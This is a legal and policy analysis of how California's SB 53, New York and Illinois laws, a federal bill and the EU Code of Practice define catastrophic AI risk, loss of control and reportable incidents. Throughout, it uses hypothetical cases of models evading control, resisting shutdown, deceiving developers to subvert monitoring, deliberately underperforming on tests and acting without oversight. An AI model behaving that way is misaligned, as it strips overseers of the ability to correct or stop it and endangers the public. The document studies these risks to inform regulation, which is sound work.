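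Whether lost business counts is less clear. The July draft of SB 53 referred to damage to "rights in money or property", and the final text refers to "damage to, or loss of, property". If a cyberattack forces a hospital to cancel operations for a week, the hospital loses income, but its buildings and equipment may be intact. On a narrow reading, much of the cost of such an outage would not be property damage.

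### The single-incident rule

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill defines an "incident". If someone releases a pathogen once and it spreads for months, the deaths arise from a single incident on any natural reading. The count is less clear if a model defrauds 25,000 people of $50,000 each by the same method over a year. The July draft would probably have counted this as a single scheme, with losses of $1.25 billion. Under the final text, a developer could argue that there were 25,000 incidents, each far below the threshold.

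Insurance lawyers have long dealt with this kind of dispute. After September 11, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers fought over whether the two planes were one "occurrence" or two, because two would have doubled the limit on the payout. Juries found one occurrence for some insurers and two for others, depending on the wording of the policies. Disputes over what counts as a "single incident" could have similarly mixed results, especially with software, where one flaw can cause separate failures in many places over several weeks.

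The single-incident requirement stops a regulator from adding up the many small harms that a widely used model, like cars or painkillers, will be involved in over its lifetime. Otherwise, almost any successful model would eventually pass $1 billion, and the category of catastrophic risk would no longer single out the most dangerous models. But the July wording would have mostly prevented this too, because unrelated harms to unrelated people don't form a scheme or a course of conduct. The final text therefore excludes some large, connected harms that the sponsors had originally meant to include.

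### Three events under SB 53

Three hypothetical events show how these rules work together. Each involves a frontier model and one of the causes that SB 53 recognizes.

- A terrorist uses a model's expert-level help to make a chemical weapon, and the attack seriously injures 60 people but kills nobody. This meets the threshold, because 60 is more than 50 and serious injuries count in full.
- A model acting without human oversight attacks ten payment networks over the course of a year. Each outage causes $200 million in damage, for a total of $2 billion. Even if all of that counts as property damage, this does not meet the threshold, because no single incident exceeds $1 billion.
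- A model escapes its developer's control in a way that could kill everyone alive. This clearly meets the threshold.

The result for the payment networks would have been different if one piece of malware had brought down all ten on the same afternoon, since that looks like one incident. The result might also have been different under the RAISE Act as first passed, which had no single-incident rule.

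SB 53 applies to the risk of such events, so a developer has to consider them before anyone is hurt. The definition classes both the chemical attack and the threat to all of humanity as catastrophic risks, and it doesn't require a developer to take more care over possible human extinction than over 60 injuries. The developer can make that distinction in its own framework but doesn't have to. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the framework's thresholds may have several tiers. The federal bill's standard of care does take the magnitude of a risk into account.

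There is a reasonable case for putting such different events in one category when the risk is misuse. A developer that tests whether its model can help with a nerve agent usually can't tell whether an attack would injure 60 people or kill 6,000, because that depends on the weather, the ventilation and the attacker's luck. The same safeguards apply either way, so a low threshold mainly identifies dangerous capabilities, including those that could cause the worst outcomes. The case is weaker for an escaped model, because the precautions against an accident that hurts 60 people, such as a human operator who can cut the power, may be useless against a model capable of threatening everyone.

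### The European Union and the developers

The EU AI Act sets no numerical threshold for systemic risk. The risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of a model's reach or because of negative effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and those effects must be able to spread at scale. Many of these effects can't be counted in casualties or dollars, and nobody can say how many privacy violations equal one death. A single figure would therefore have left out much of what the Act protects.

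This wording would probably cover all three of the events above. The EU Code of Practice lists chemical weapons, loss of control and cyber offense among the risks that a signatory must assess, whatever the expected number of victims. Ten attacks on payment networks in one year would also be strong evidence of an effect on the market. But a provider can't work out in advance where "significant" begins and has to rely on the Code and on the Commission's judgment.

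Some developers have used much higher figures than the American legislatures. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave similar figures as an example of catastrophic risk. Their damage figures are at least a hundred times the one in SB 53.

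SB 53 requires a framework for catastrophic risks as the statute defines them, so a developer can't comply simply by publishing a document built around the higher figures. An attack with 300 casualties would be catastrophic under California's law but fall below OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm. The gap may matter less in practice, because developers mostly set their internal thresholds by what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen, and a model with that ability is dangerous at either scale. It would matter more for cyberattacks, since many more of them could cost $2 billion than $200 billion.

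### The case for a number, and where the numbers come from

According to the July analysis, the sponsors chose a numerical threshold mainly to limit the law to extreme cases. Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor, described the frameworks that SB 53 requires as a way to manage "the most severe risks". After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the sponsors needed a narrower bill, and a number is an easy way to show legislators that ordinary chatbot mistakes fall outside it.

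A number also makes the law easier to apply. SB 53 requires developers to report harm from a catastrophic risk within 15 days, and it protects employees who report a serious danger from such a risk. An engineer deciding whether to report can count casualties more easily than she can judge whether they are "mass". Federal law defines a "mass killing" as three or more killings in a single incident. If SB 1047 had become law, a court could have used that threshold or a far higher one.

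Opponents still objected to the definition despite its numbers. The California Legislature's floor analysis quotes the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which called the definition "overly expansive and ambiguous" and complained that it lacked clear and objective thresholds. This criticism is wrong about the amount of harm, since few legal thresholds are clearer than 50 people and $1 billion, but it has some merit for the definition's tests for likelihood and loss of control. Part of the group's letter also seems to concern an earlier text, because the group objects to the phrase "materially likely", while the definition by then referred to a "foreseeable and material risk".

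A better objection is that the figures are clear but unexplained. The committee's reason for a high threshold would support 100, 500 or 5,000 casualties just as well as 50. The analysts discuss the definition without comparing the figures with past disasters or explaining why it pairs $1 billion with 50 casualties.

One way to check the pairing is to put a dollar value on deaths. The US Department of Transportation, when deciding whether safety rules are worth their cost, valued preventing one death at $13.7 million in 2024. At that rate, $1 billion corresponds to about 73 deaths, between the 50 in the final text and the 100 in the July draft, so the two tests are roughly in proportion for deaths. They are far out of proportion for injuries, because the department values preventing a "serious" injury at about a tenth of a death. Fifty-one such injuries come to roughly $73 million, yet they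 count as catastrophic while $900 million in property damage does not. Legislators haven't explained why the gap is this large, though they may well want to protect people more than property.

The figures will also be hard to correct. The federal bill would allow a Commerce Department official to raise the thresholds for training compute, revenue and spending, but not those for harm. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of the models and developers covered, but it need not recommend changes to the definition of catastrophic risk. The dollar figure is also not adjusted for inflation. If prices rose by 3 percent a year, $1 billion would be worth about $740 million in today's money after a decade, so the law would gradually cover smaller incidents.

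The thresholds are not arbitrary in a way that should trouble a court. Legislatures have to pick a number, and nobody can derive speed limits or voting ages either. An explanation would still help the next legislature decide whether to copy the figures. So far, New York and the drafters in Congress have adopted California's.

### Harm that builds up gradually

Counting casualties from one incident suits only sudden catastrophes, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025) that existential catastrophes can also be gradual. She distinguishes decisive risk, in which a very powerful AI system causes extinction or irreversible collapse in one abrupt event, from accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions, none existential on its own, weaken society over time until it can no longer absorb a shock.

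Her argument relies on treating society as a set of connected systems, including the economy, politics and security. AI-generated manipulation might reduce trust in elections, for example, while automation destabilizes employment and cyberattacks become more frequent. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with, because a government that citizens distrust will struggle to manage an economic crisis. Eventually an event that a healthy society would have survived sets off a collapse caused mostly by the earlier problems.

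None of the early stages would meet the American thresholds. They involve many incidents, many developers and losses that are often neither injuries nor property damage. Even a threshold of five casualties would not cover a loss of trust. Restoring the July wording would not help much, because the actions of a dozen competing companies and their customers aren't one scheme or course of conduct.

California's legislators knew about gradual harms when they chose this definition. Both analyses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describe "systemic risks" such as labor market disruption, dependence on a few models in healthcare and finance, and the use of AI to suppress dissent. They call the possible consequences for democracy and human rights profound. The definition excludes these risks unless they lead to a qualifying incident, presumably because the sponsors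 were trying to pass a narrow bill.

Kasirzadeh gives a persuasive reason not to equate existential risk with sudden disaster, but the argument is less useful for setting a threshold. Almost any social problem could contribute to a future collapse, just as almost any act could under the value-based definitions that Greaves discusses. A developer also can't measure how much its model contributes to declining public trust the way it can test whether the model helps someone make a nerve agent. There is also limited evidence that small harms from AI reinforce one another instead of prompting societies to adapt.

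The European approach can better account for accumulative risk. The Code of Practice asks signatories to consider whether a risk could compound or cascade and whether its effects would be hard to reverse. But each provider assesses only its own models, while accumulative risk arises across the whole market. A government agency is better placed to watch for it, for example by tracking how many hospitals and banks depend on the same model.

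## Which capabilities count

A casualty threshold alone would bring too many events under a frontier AI law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also requires that a frontier model have given expert-level help with a weapon, committed an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Suppose an engineer asks a frontier model to check the plans for a footbridge, the model misses an error, and the bridge later collapses and kills 60 people. The law on negligent engineering already covers such accidents. SB 53 excludes this one, even though the toll is above its threshold and the model contributed to it, because the accident had none of the three causes the bill accepts.

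A list of causes also tells developers what to look for in advance. A laboratory can test whether a model helps a beginner culture a microbe, but it can't test whether the model will cause 50 deaths. Under the July 2025 draft of SB 53, harm counted only if it came from an incident "involving a dangerous capability", a term the draft defined with a list of capabilities, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). By September the sponsors had moved the list into the definition of catastrophic risk, which now refers to what a model does in the incident. The final text still requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

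### Closed and open lists

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act bill have closed lists, so harm from any other cause doesn't count. SB 1047 ended its list with a general clause, and the EU Code of Practice combines a short list with a duty to look for further risks. Every text in the table covers some form of unsupervised conduct or loss of control.

| Text | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks | Manipulation | Anything else |
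| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 | Creation or use | Attacks on critical infrastructure that a model conducts or gives instructions for | Not listed | Other grave harms of comparable severity |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Expert-level assistance | Conducting or assisting any attack | Not listed | No |
| SB 53 as enacted | Expert-level assistance | Attacks without meaningful human oversight | Not listed | No |
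| FRONTIER Act bill | Assistance that is not publicly available | As in SB 53, plus help with a "cyber weapon" | Not listed | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Enabling attacks or accidents | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Listed | Duty to look for further risks |

Revisions to SB 53 left a gap in its coverage of hacking. If a gang directed a model step by step in an attack on hospital networks and 120 patients died, the July draft would have covered the attack because the model assisted in it. The final text covers a cyberattack only if it happens without meaningful human oversight, and the gang would be overseeing this one closely. The weapons clause doesn't apply either, because it omits cyber weapons. Yet the California Legislature's findings in the same act list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the malicious uses that worried it. The federal bill would probably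 cover the attack if a court accepted that the gang's malware was a "cyber weapon", which the bill doesn't define.

A closed list can also miss a danger that nobody thought of in time. To allow for this, SB 1047 covered other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog. But "comparable severity" sets a threshold for the size of a harm without restricting its cause. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the listed items. But it isn't obvious what a nerve agent has in common with a theft by an unsupervised AI model, so a developer in 2024 would have had little idea what else to test for.

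*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires a company that signs it to treat four specified risks as present in every covered model and to follow a process for finding others. The company lists risks that might be systemic, analyzes their nature and sources, and decides which of them its model poses. It must draw on examples that include major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, threats to democratic processes and concentration of power.

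The Code's version is fairer to developers than SB 1047's clause would have been. The company itself looks for risks beyond the listed ones before release, so it doesn't have to guess what a court will add to the list after a disaster. However, a company that would rather not find a fifth risk can conclude that none of the candidates is systemic. It must describe its search in a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, but an official who disagrees has to dispute the company's judgment and can't simply point to a missing test.

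### The weapons clause

SB 53 doesn't define "expert-level assistance". It most likely means help as good as a specialist could give, which an evaluator could check by, for example, comparing a model's answers with those of working virologists. But patient help at the level of a good laboratory technician might be enough to get a beginner past the step where most fail, and a developer could argue that such help isn't "expert-level".

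The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives drops the expert test and covers any "assistance that is not publicly available". Technician-level help would then count if people couldn't get it elsewhere. But if a rival company has released a model that gives the same help to anyone who asks, a developer could argue that the assistance is publicly available and that its own model adds no catastrophic risk. The bill's separate exclusion for public information blocks that argument by not counting what people can get only from a foundation model, the statutes' term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model, but the weapons clause doesn't include this restriction.

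Both American texts cover only making and releasing a weapon. The Code covers a wider range of activities, from design and acquisition to distribution and use. If a model helped someone steal chemical shells from an army depot, the Code would clearly cover the theft. California's text would not, because theft is neither creation nor release, but it would cover help with setting off the shells afterwards.

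### Information that is already public

Both SB 53 and the federal bill exclude risks from information that people could already find "in a substantially similar form" in a source other than a foundation model. The idea is that a developer should answer only for the danger its model adds. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the exclusion among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

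The exclusion in SB 1047, quoted in *Guide to SB 1047*, instead applied to information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model. Smaller models were not covered, so they could count as public sources. The discussion in *My takes on SB 1047* includes two interpretations. Under the first, a developer could be liable for supplying public information that an ordinary person wouldn't know. The second, given in reply, was that the test depended on whether an ordinary person could access the information, not whether they already knew it. Since smaller models already put nearly all published information within ordinary people's reach, a covered model would almost have to do original intellectual work before its developer was liable. The second interpretation fits the wording better, and it shows how broad the exclusion could have been. SB 53 prevents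 this by not counting any foundation model as a source, whatever its size.

The main remaining uncertainty is the meaning of "substantially similar form". The California committee's July analysis describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to explore whether people without specialized training could create a pandemic pathogen. Within an hour they had four candidate pathogens, methods of production and advice on suppliers that might not screen orders. Most of those facts were presumably public. The exclusion covers nearly everything the students obtained if it applies to each fact separately, but very little if it applies to the assembled answer, which they would otherwise have had to piece together from scattered sources.

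The second reading is more convincing. The word "form" would add almost nothing to the sentence if it were enough for the separate facts to appear in forty different papers, and an attacker saves time by getting those facts already assembled. But a developer has an obvious interest in the first reading, and no court has yet chosen between the two. It is also unclear under the statute whether an article behind a journal's paywall is "publicly accessible".

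The exclusion covers only information that a model outputs. It would not protect a developer whose model orders materials or operates laboratory equipment, even if every step is in a textbook. It also does not cover discoveries. The July analysis mentions a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, some of them new. The exclusion would not have covered the new molecules, because they had not been published, but SB 53 would still not have applied, because the system was a specialized tool and not a foundation model.

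### From the AI Act to the four specified risks

The EU AI Act doesn't list dangerous capabilities in its definition of systemic risk. It starts from how advanced the model is. Articles 3(64) and 3(65), which the Code reproduces, amount to four conditions:

1. The model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that they match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.
2. The risk is specific to those capabilities.
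3. The risk has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to people or society.
4. The impact can spread at scale through the value chain, meaning the businesses and users that build on the model.

The capabilities that meet the first condition change as the technology advances. A capability that only the best models had in 2025 may be common by 2027 and no less dangerous. On a literal reading, the risk from it would then stop being systemic, because it would no longer be specific to the most advanced models. That would be absurd if the capability were helping people make biological weapons.

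Recital 110 of the Act supplies the examples that the articles lack. They include lower barriers to making chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves, harmful bias and disinformation. The drafters of the Code used it, along with international practice, to arrive at the four specified risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including significantly lower barriers for malicious actors and significantly greater potential impact.
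- Loss of control over a model.
- Cyber offense, such as automated discovery of software flaws and attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of the beliefs or behavior of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

Companies that sign the Code must assess the four listed risks whether or not the capability behind them is still rare, so the list also avoids the absurd result about old capabilities.

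Samwald and colleagues divide the sources of risk into capabilities, propensities and affordances. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as deceiving users or disregarding the law. Affordances are what its setup and surroundings allow, such as access to tools, many users or a lack of human supervision. The Code lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other sources, and treats none of these lists as complete.

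This division matters because the same capability can be dangerous in one setting and fairly harmless in another. A model that finds software flaws may be useful to a bank's security team that runs it offline on a copy of the bank's own code. The risk rises if the developer connects the model to the internet, or if training leaves it inclined to finish a task by any available means. A developer that tested only for capability would get the same score in each case. Propensities matter most for accidents. In misuse, the harmful intention comes from a person, so the evaluator mainly needs to know what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold.

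### What the drafters moved

The Code's experts shortened its list of risks between the first of their three drafts, in November 2024, and the final text, in July 2025. The first draft listed six, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*. These were early versions of the final four, plus the automation of AI research and large-scale discrimination. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's draft AI Code* explains that automated research was a concern because it could greatly speed up AI development and make its course unpredictable.

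The final Code has no separate entry for automated research, but it includes it in the list of capabilities, and its description of loss of control mentions models that autonomously create or improve other AI systems. This placement is sensible because automated research doesn't itself injure anyone. The entry on manipulation became narrower. Gilbert + Tobin's summary of the first draft mentions loss of trust in the media and the homogenization of knowledge, which could happen without anyone intending them, while the final entry requires strategic distortion of what people believe or do.

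The most disputed change was to discrimination, which the third draft moved to an optional list, along with privacy, in March 2025. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) attributed this to a narrow interpretation of the Act, under which a risk counts only if high-impact capabilities cause it. A crude hiring model can discriminate as badly as an advanced one, so discrimination would not count as a frontier risk. The center objected that recital 110 names bias and privacy. A joint letter from civil society groups, published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), added that the draft now included fundamental rights only for information and did not indicate where an investigation should start.

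The narrow interpretation is closer to Article 3(65), which requires a risk to be "specific to" high-impact capabilities, and a recital can't remove words from an article. But the recital shows that legislators thought bias could sometimes qualify. The final Code includes non-discrimination and privacy among the examples that companies "will draw upon" when they compile their list of possible risks, which is firmer than the third draft's "potential consideration". Neither is a specified risk, so a company can examine discrimination and decide that its model poses no systemic risk of it.

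That difference in status affects how a company must measure the risk. For each specified risk, it must define measurable levels of danger in terms of capability. For other risks, it may use different criteria if capability levels don't suit them. Discrimination fits such levels poorly because a model can become more capable without becoming more biased, which may be partly why discrimination is not on the short list.

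### From a phrase to a test

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer treats a model as more dangerous and takes further precautions. SB 53 leaves the thresholds to the developer, who must describe how it defines and assesses them. The federal bill would also require a developer to identify its thresholds and assess each model against them. The Code goes further by requiring that at least one level lie above what the model can currently do, and that the company estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest level any of its existing models has reached. This is meant to keep a developer from discovering that it needs new safeguards only after it has trained the model.

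A hypothetical example shows how a developer might get from the words "catastrophic risk" to a number, using a biological weapon:

1. The developer starts from the statute. SB 53 concerns a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from expert-level assistance with a biological weapon, among other things.
2. It writes a scenario. A person with a biology degree but little laboratory experience uses the model for several months to try to produce a known pathogen.
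3. It asks specialists where such people usually fail, and they say that beginners can follow a written procedure but can't work out why an experiment went wrong.
4. It turns this into a claim about capability. The model lets a substantially larger share of beginners complete a difficult laboratory procedure.
5. It tests the claim in a human uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. Participants work with a harmless organism that needs similar techniques.
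6. It sets the threshold before seeing the results. The model passes it if its help raises the success rate by at least 10 percentage points.

Suppose 24 of 100 people succeed with the model and 10 of 100 succeed without it. The estimated uplift is 14 points, above the 10-point threshold. With groups this size, however, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 24 points, so the true uplift could be above or below the threshold. The Code requires a safety margin for this uncertainty, which is a strong reason to treat the threshold as passed. Under SB 53, the developer would follow whatever rule it had written into its own framework.

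The exclusion for public information affects the design of the study. Under SB 53, the comparison group should have books and search engines but no foundation model, because the statute does not count foundation models as public sources. This is hard to arrange because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. A developer that relied on the loophole in the federal weapons clause might let the comparison group use a rival's public chatbot. The measured uplift would then shrink, perhaps to zero, even though neither model had become safer.

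Testing the public version of the model could also give a falsely low result, because it may refuse to help. The Code therefore requires evaluators to have access to the version with the fewest safeguards and to match the skill that real attackers would bring to getting around refusals. Evaluators must also minimize the risk that the model recognizes a test and deliberately performs badly. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is enough for automated questions but leaves little time for a laboratory study with 200 participants.

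The weakest step is inferring a casualty figure from laboratory results. Nobody can tell from a 14-point uplift on a harmless organism how many people would die in an attack. The 10-point threshold is also a judgment. Another developer could choose 30 points, publish its reasons and still comply with SB 53, so the same model could exceed one company's threshold but not another's.

### Superintelligence and overall power

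Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill in September 2026 that would define the danger by a system's overall power. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban developing or deploying "artificial superintelligence". A system would qualify if it matched or exceeded human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It would also qualify if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, presumably forced dissolution.

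The text they released is a summary, so the final wording may be more careful. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the full bill was not yet available on the day of the announcement, and in mid-September WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* still listed it among bills not yet formally introduced.

A definition of this kind has an advantage over a closed list because it doesn't depend on predicting how a system would do harm. Its second part would cover a system that could set up a bloodless dictatorship, and SB 53 would not. The definition also needs no casualty figure, and it comes closer than any of the American frontier laws to what Bostrom and Ord mean by existential risk.

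The first part sets a surprisingly low bar, because "match" describes something closer to artificial general intelligence than to superintelligence. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders' office that is inconsistent with this wording, referring to systems that "surpass human intelligence". The summary also doesn't specify which humans the systems must match. A prosecutor could argue that chatbots already on sale are illegal if the comparison is with an average adult on written tasks. If it is with the best specialist in each field, a developer could defend a very powerful system by pointing to a few subjects in which it was merely good.

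The second part is hard to test directly, because no one can safely check whether a system could disempower humanity. An evaluator would instead have to test for components of that ability, such as long-term planning, persuasion, hacking and evading shutdown. "Undermining" the government is also far easier than overthrowing it, and a tool for mass-producing fake election notices might do so without threatening humanity.

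The summary and the statement from Sanders' office differ on what should happen to systems with narrower dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. In the summary, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of those abilities, while the statement lists such systems among those the bill would ban. Either way, the agency would have to decide which abilities count and how to detect them. To enforce the ban on superintelligence, it would also need a set of tasks, a human comparison group and a passing score. Companies would soon design their models to stay just below that score.

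## How accidents and loss of control are defined

Misuse is easier to define than an accident because criminal law already defines many of the harmful acts. Making a nerve agent is a crime with or without a model's help, so drafters can name the weapon and then specify how much help is too much. An accident has no wrongdoer, so drafters have to describe what the model did, or what people could no longer make it do, and nobody may have seen that behavior yet. People can also lose control to different degrees. A model might keep working for ten seconds after its user presses stop, copy itself to another machine in the same building, or copy itself to a country where its developer can't reach it. All three involve some loss of control, but few people would call the ten-second delay a step toward catastrophe.

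The word "accident" also covers two different kinds of event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates intent (whether anyone meant the harm) from competency (whether the model caused it by succeeding or by failing). An accident can happen because a model fails at something people wanted, as when a hospital model misreads its records and gives sixty patients the wrong dose, or because it succeeds at something people didn't want, such as breaking into another company's network to finish an errand. Nobody intended the harm in either case, but the American definitions mostly cover the break-in and leave out the wrong dose.

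### Judging a model as if it were a person

SB 53's clause on unsupervised conduct covers cyberattacks and any act by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. Courts have long experience with these four crimes, so the California Legislature could use them instead of predicting how a model would do harm. The amended version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the clause word for word, as does a pre-enactment text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the enacted Illinois version as closely tracking the other two states' definitions. The FRONTIER Act bill changes only a few words of the clause.

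The difficulty is that these crimes depend on a state of mind. Murder requires malice, and theft requires an intent to deprive the owner of the property. Assault requires less in California, where an attacker who knows the facts that make an act likely to injure somebody needn't want to injure anyone. Nobody knows whether a model can have malice, and a court could read the clause in at least three ways:

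- On a literal reading, the model itself must have the guilty mind. The clause would then cover little except cyberattacks, and courts avoid readings that leave a provision with nothing to do.
- On an acts-only reading, the state of mind doesn't matter. The sixty wrong doses would then count as murder if they were fatal, although a nurse who made the same mistake would not be a murderer.
- On an inference reading, the court looks at what the model did and wrote, and considers whether a jury would infer intent if a person had left the same record.

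The inference reading fits the wording best. The clause treats the conduct as if a human had committed it, and juries already infer intent from conduct because they can't observe a defendant's thoughts. The weakness of this reading is that evidence of a model's intent may be unreliable. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a written plan to take the money would be strong evidence of intent if a person had left it. But a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produces its behavior. Samwald and colleagues list "unfaithful" reasoning among the undesirable tendencies that a developer might prevent by filtering training data. Corporate criminal law handles a similar problem by attributing an employee's intent to the company, but that doesn't help here because the clause applies only where no person was meaningfully involved.

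On this reading, the clause probably doesn't cover honest mistakes, such as an agent moving $1.2 billion to its user's account because it wrongly concluded that another company owed the money. A person who takes money in the honest belief that they are entitled to it generally lacks the intent for theft.

The clause also excludes carelessness, which is what most people mean by an accident, because manslaughter isn't on its list of crimes. If an agent running a chemical plant carelessly raised the pressure to meet a production target and caused an explosion that killed 60 workers, the clause wouldn't apply, because a human operator who did the same would be guilty of manslaughter at most. That could change if the agent's log recorded that workers would probably die, since California treats conscious disregard for life as a form of malice, which murder requires.

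The EU Code of Practice includes "lawlessness" in its list of model propensities instead of relying on criminal law. A model has this propensity if it acts without reasonable regard to the legal duties of "similarly situated persons" or to other people's legally protected interests. This resembles negligence, so it would cover the chemical plant without anyone having to decide what the model intended. The wording would be far too broad for a statute that penalized every instance, because legal duties include minor ones such as parking rules. But a company that signs the Code only has to take lawlessness into account when it looks for risks.

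### What counts as human oversight

The conduct clause applies only when a model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), leaves out "supervision", which probably makes no difference. Neither text defines the phrase.

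The words apply to the harmful conduct, not to the job as a whole. If a manager approves an agent's plan to repair a billing system, and the agent later breaks into a supplier's network to get a missing file, the break-in should count because the manager oversaw only the repair.

A reviewer who approves everything is a harder case. Someone who signs off 400 actions an hour has nine seconds for each. European data protection regulators faced a similar problem with automated decisions about individuals. Their guidance requires more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. An American court could reasonably add that the reviewer needs time and information, since nine seconds may be enough to check a routine email but far too little to check a change to a hospital's network.

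The clause also leaves unclear whether a person must be watching the model or only able to step in. If being able to step in were enough, the clause would cover very little, because almost every commercial model has an operator who could switch it off, so the better test is whether someone is actually watching. Oversight by a second model doesn't count, however good it is, because the oversight must be human, but oversight by a person whom the second model alerts in time might count.

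Oddly, this condition means that the clause doesn't apply if a supervisor watches an agent empty customers' accounts and does nothing, because the agent had human oversight. The supervisor can be held liable instead, which is presumably why the drafters accepted the gap. But a developer might also use the condition to narrow its risk assessment by assuming that its customers will watch their agents closely. That assumption needs evidence, which a developer that sells agents to work overnight would have trouble providing.

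### Evading control

The American texts cover loss of control itself in one short clause, about a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". They don't define "evading" or "control", or specify how long the evasion must last. The EU Code's fuller description refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists conditions from which this may emerge, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

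The American clause covers a model evading control, while the European description covers people losing the ability to direct a model or shut it down. If a developer locks itself out of its own servers while a model is running on them, the event fits the European description, but the model hasn't evaded anything. If a thief steals a model and runs it at home, control passes from the developer to the thief. Neither wording fits this case very well, because the model did nothing and a human can still switch it off. The same is true when a developer deliberately publishes a model for anyone to download.

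"Evading" may also suggest a purpose, though less strongly than "theft" does, since people speak of a virus evading the immune system. A Californian court has reason to read the word broadly, because the act's findings express concern about "malfunctions" and "loss of control", and another section directs courts to construe the act liberally. New York's corresponding finding refers to "catastrophic risks" but not to malfunctions or loss of control, so a developer there has slightly more room to argue that an aimless malfunction isn't evasion.

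"Reliably" is the most useful word in the European description because it makes control a matter of degree. The Code doesn't specify how reliable control must be, which leaves that difficult decision to the company. If users give a model a million stop commands a day and it obeys 99.9 percent of them, it disobeys a thousand times a day. That might be tolerable in a writing assistant but alarming in an agent that runs a power station. A signatory could include a failure rate for stop commands in the measurable danger levels it has to set.

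Neither approach requires harm to have occurred, but harm must be possible on the scale that each law sets. A model that resists shutdown but could do nothing worse than waste some electricity would fall outside both. For doubtful cases, the Code uses the probability and severity of harm.

The Code's list of sources is more useful to a developer than the word "evading", because a developer can test for deception or self-replication before anything goes wrong. SB 53 compensates slightly in its rules on frameworks, which require a large developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of a model, including the risk that the model will circumvent "oversight mechanisms". New York and Illinois copied this requirement. The federal bill omits it from its list of framework contents and requires only that the developer review its assessments before deciding whether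 to use a model internally. The omission matters because developers usually run their most capable models internally before anyone outside can see them misbehave.

### Incidents that developers must report

All of these American texts also define a "critical safety incident", an event that a developer must report. The definitions list the same four kinds of event but differ on whether someone must already have been harmed. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

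| Event | SB 53, amended RAISE Act and Illinois text | SB 53's whistleblower chapter | FRONTIER Act bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone gains unauthorized access to the weights, alters them or removes them | Only if death or bodily injury results | Only if death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property results | Always |
| Loss of control of the model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Always |
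| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | Always | Always | Always |
| The model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to elicit this | If it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | If it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | If it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

The injury condition produces strange results, because it can exclude an event that is a better warning of catastrophe than one it includes. If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights of the most capable model in California, the developer doesn't have to report the theft until it leads to an injury, which could happen a year later or never. If a developer loses control of a frontier model in a warehouse and a robot arm bruises one worker as a result, the developer must report it, because "bodily injury" doesn't have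 to be serious.

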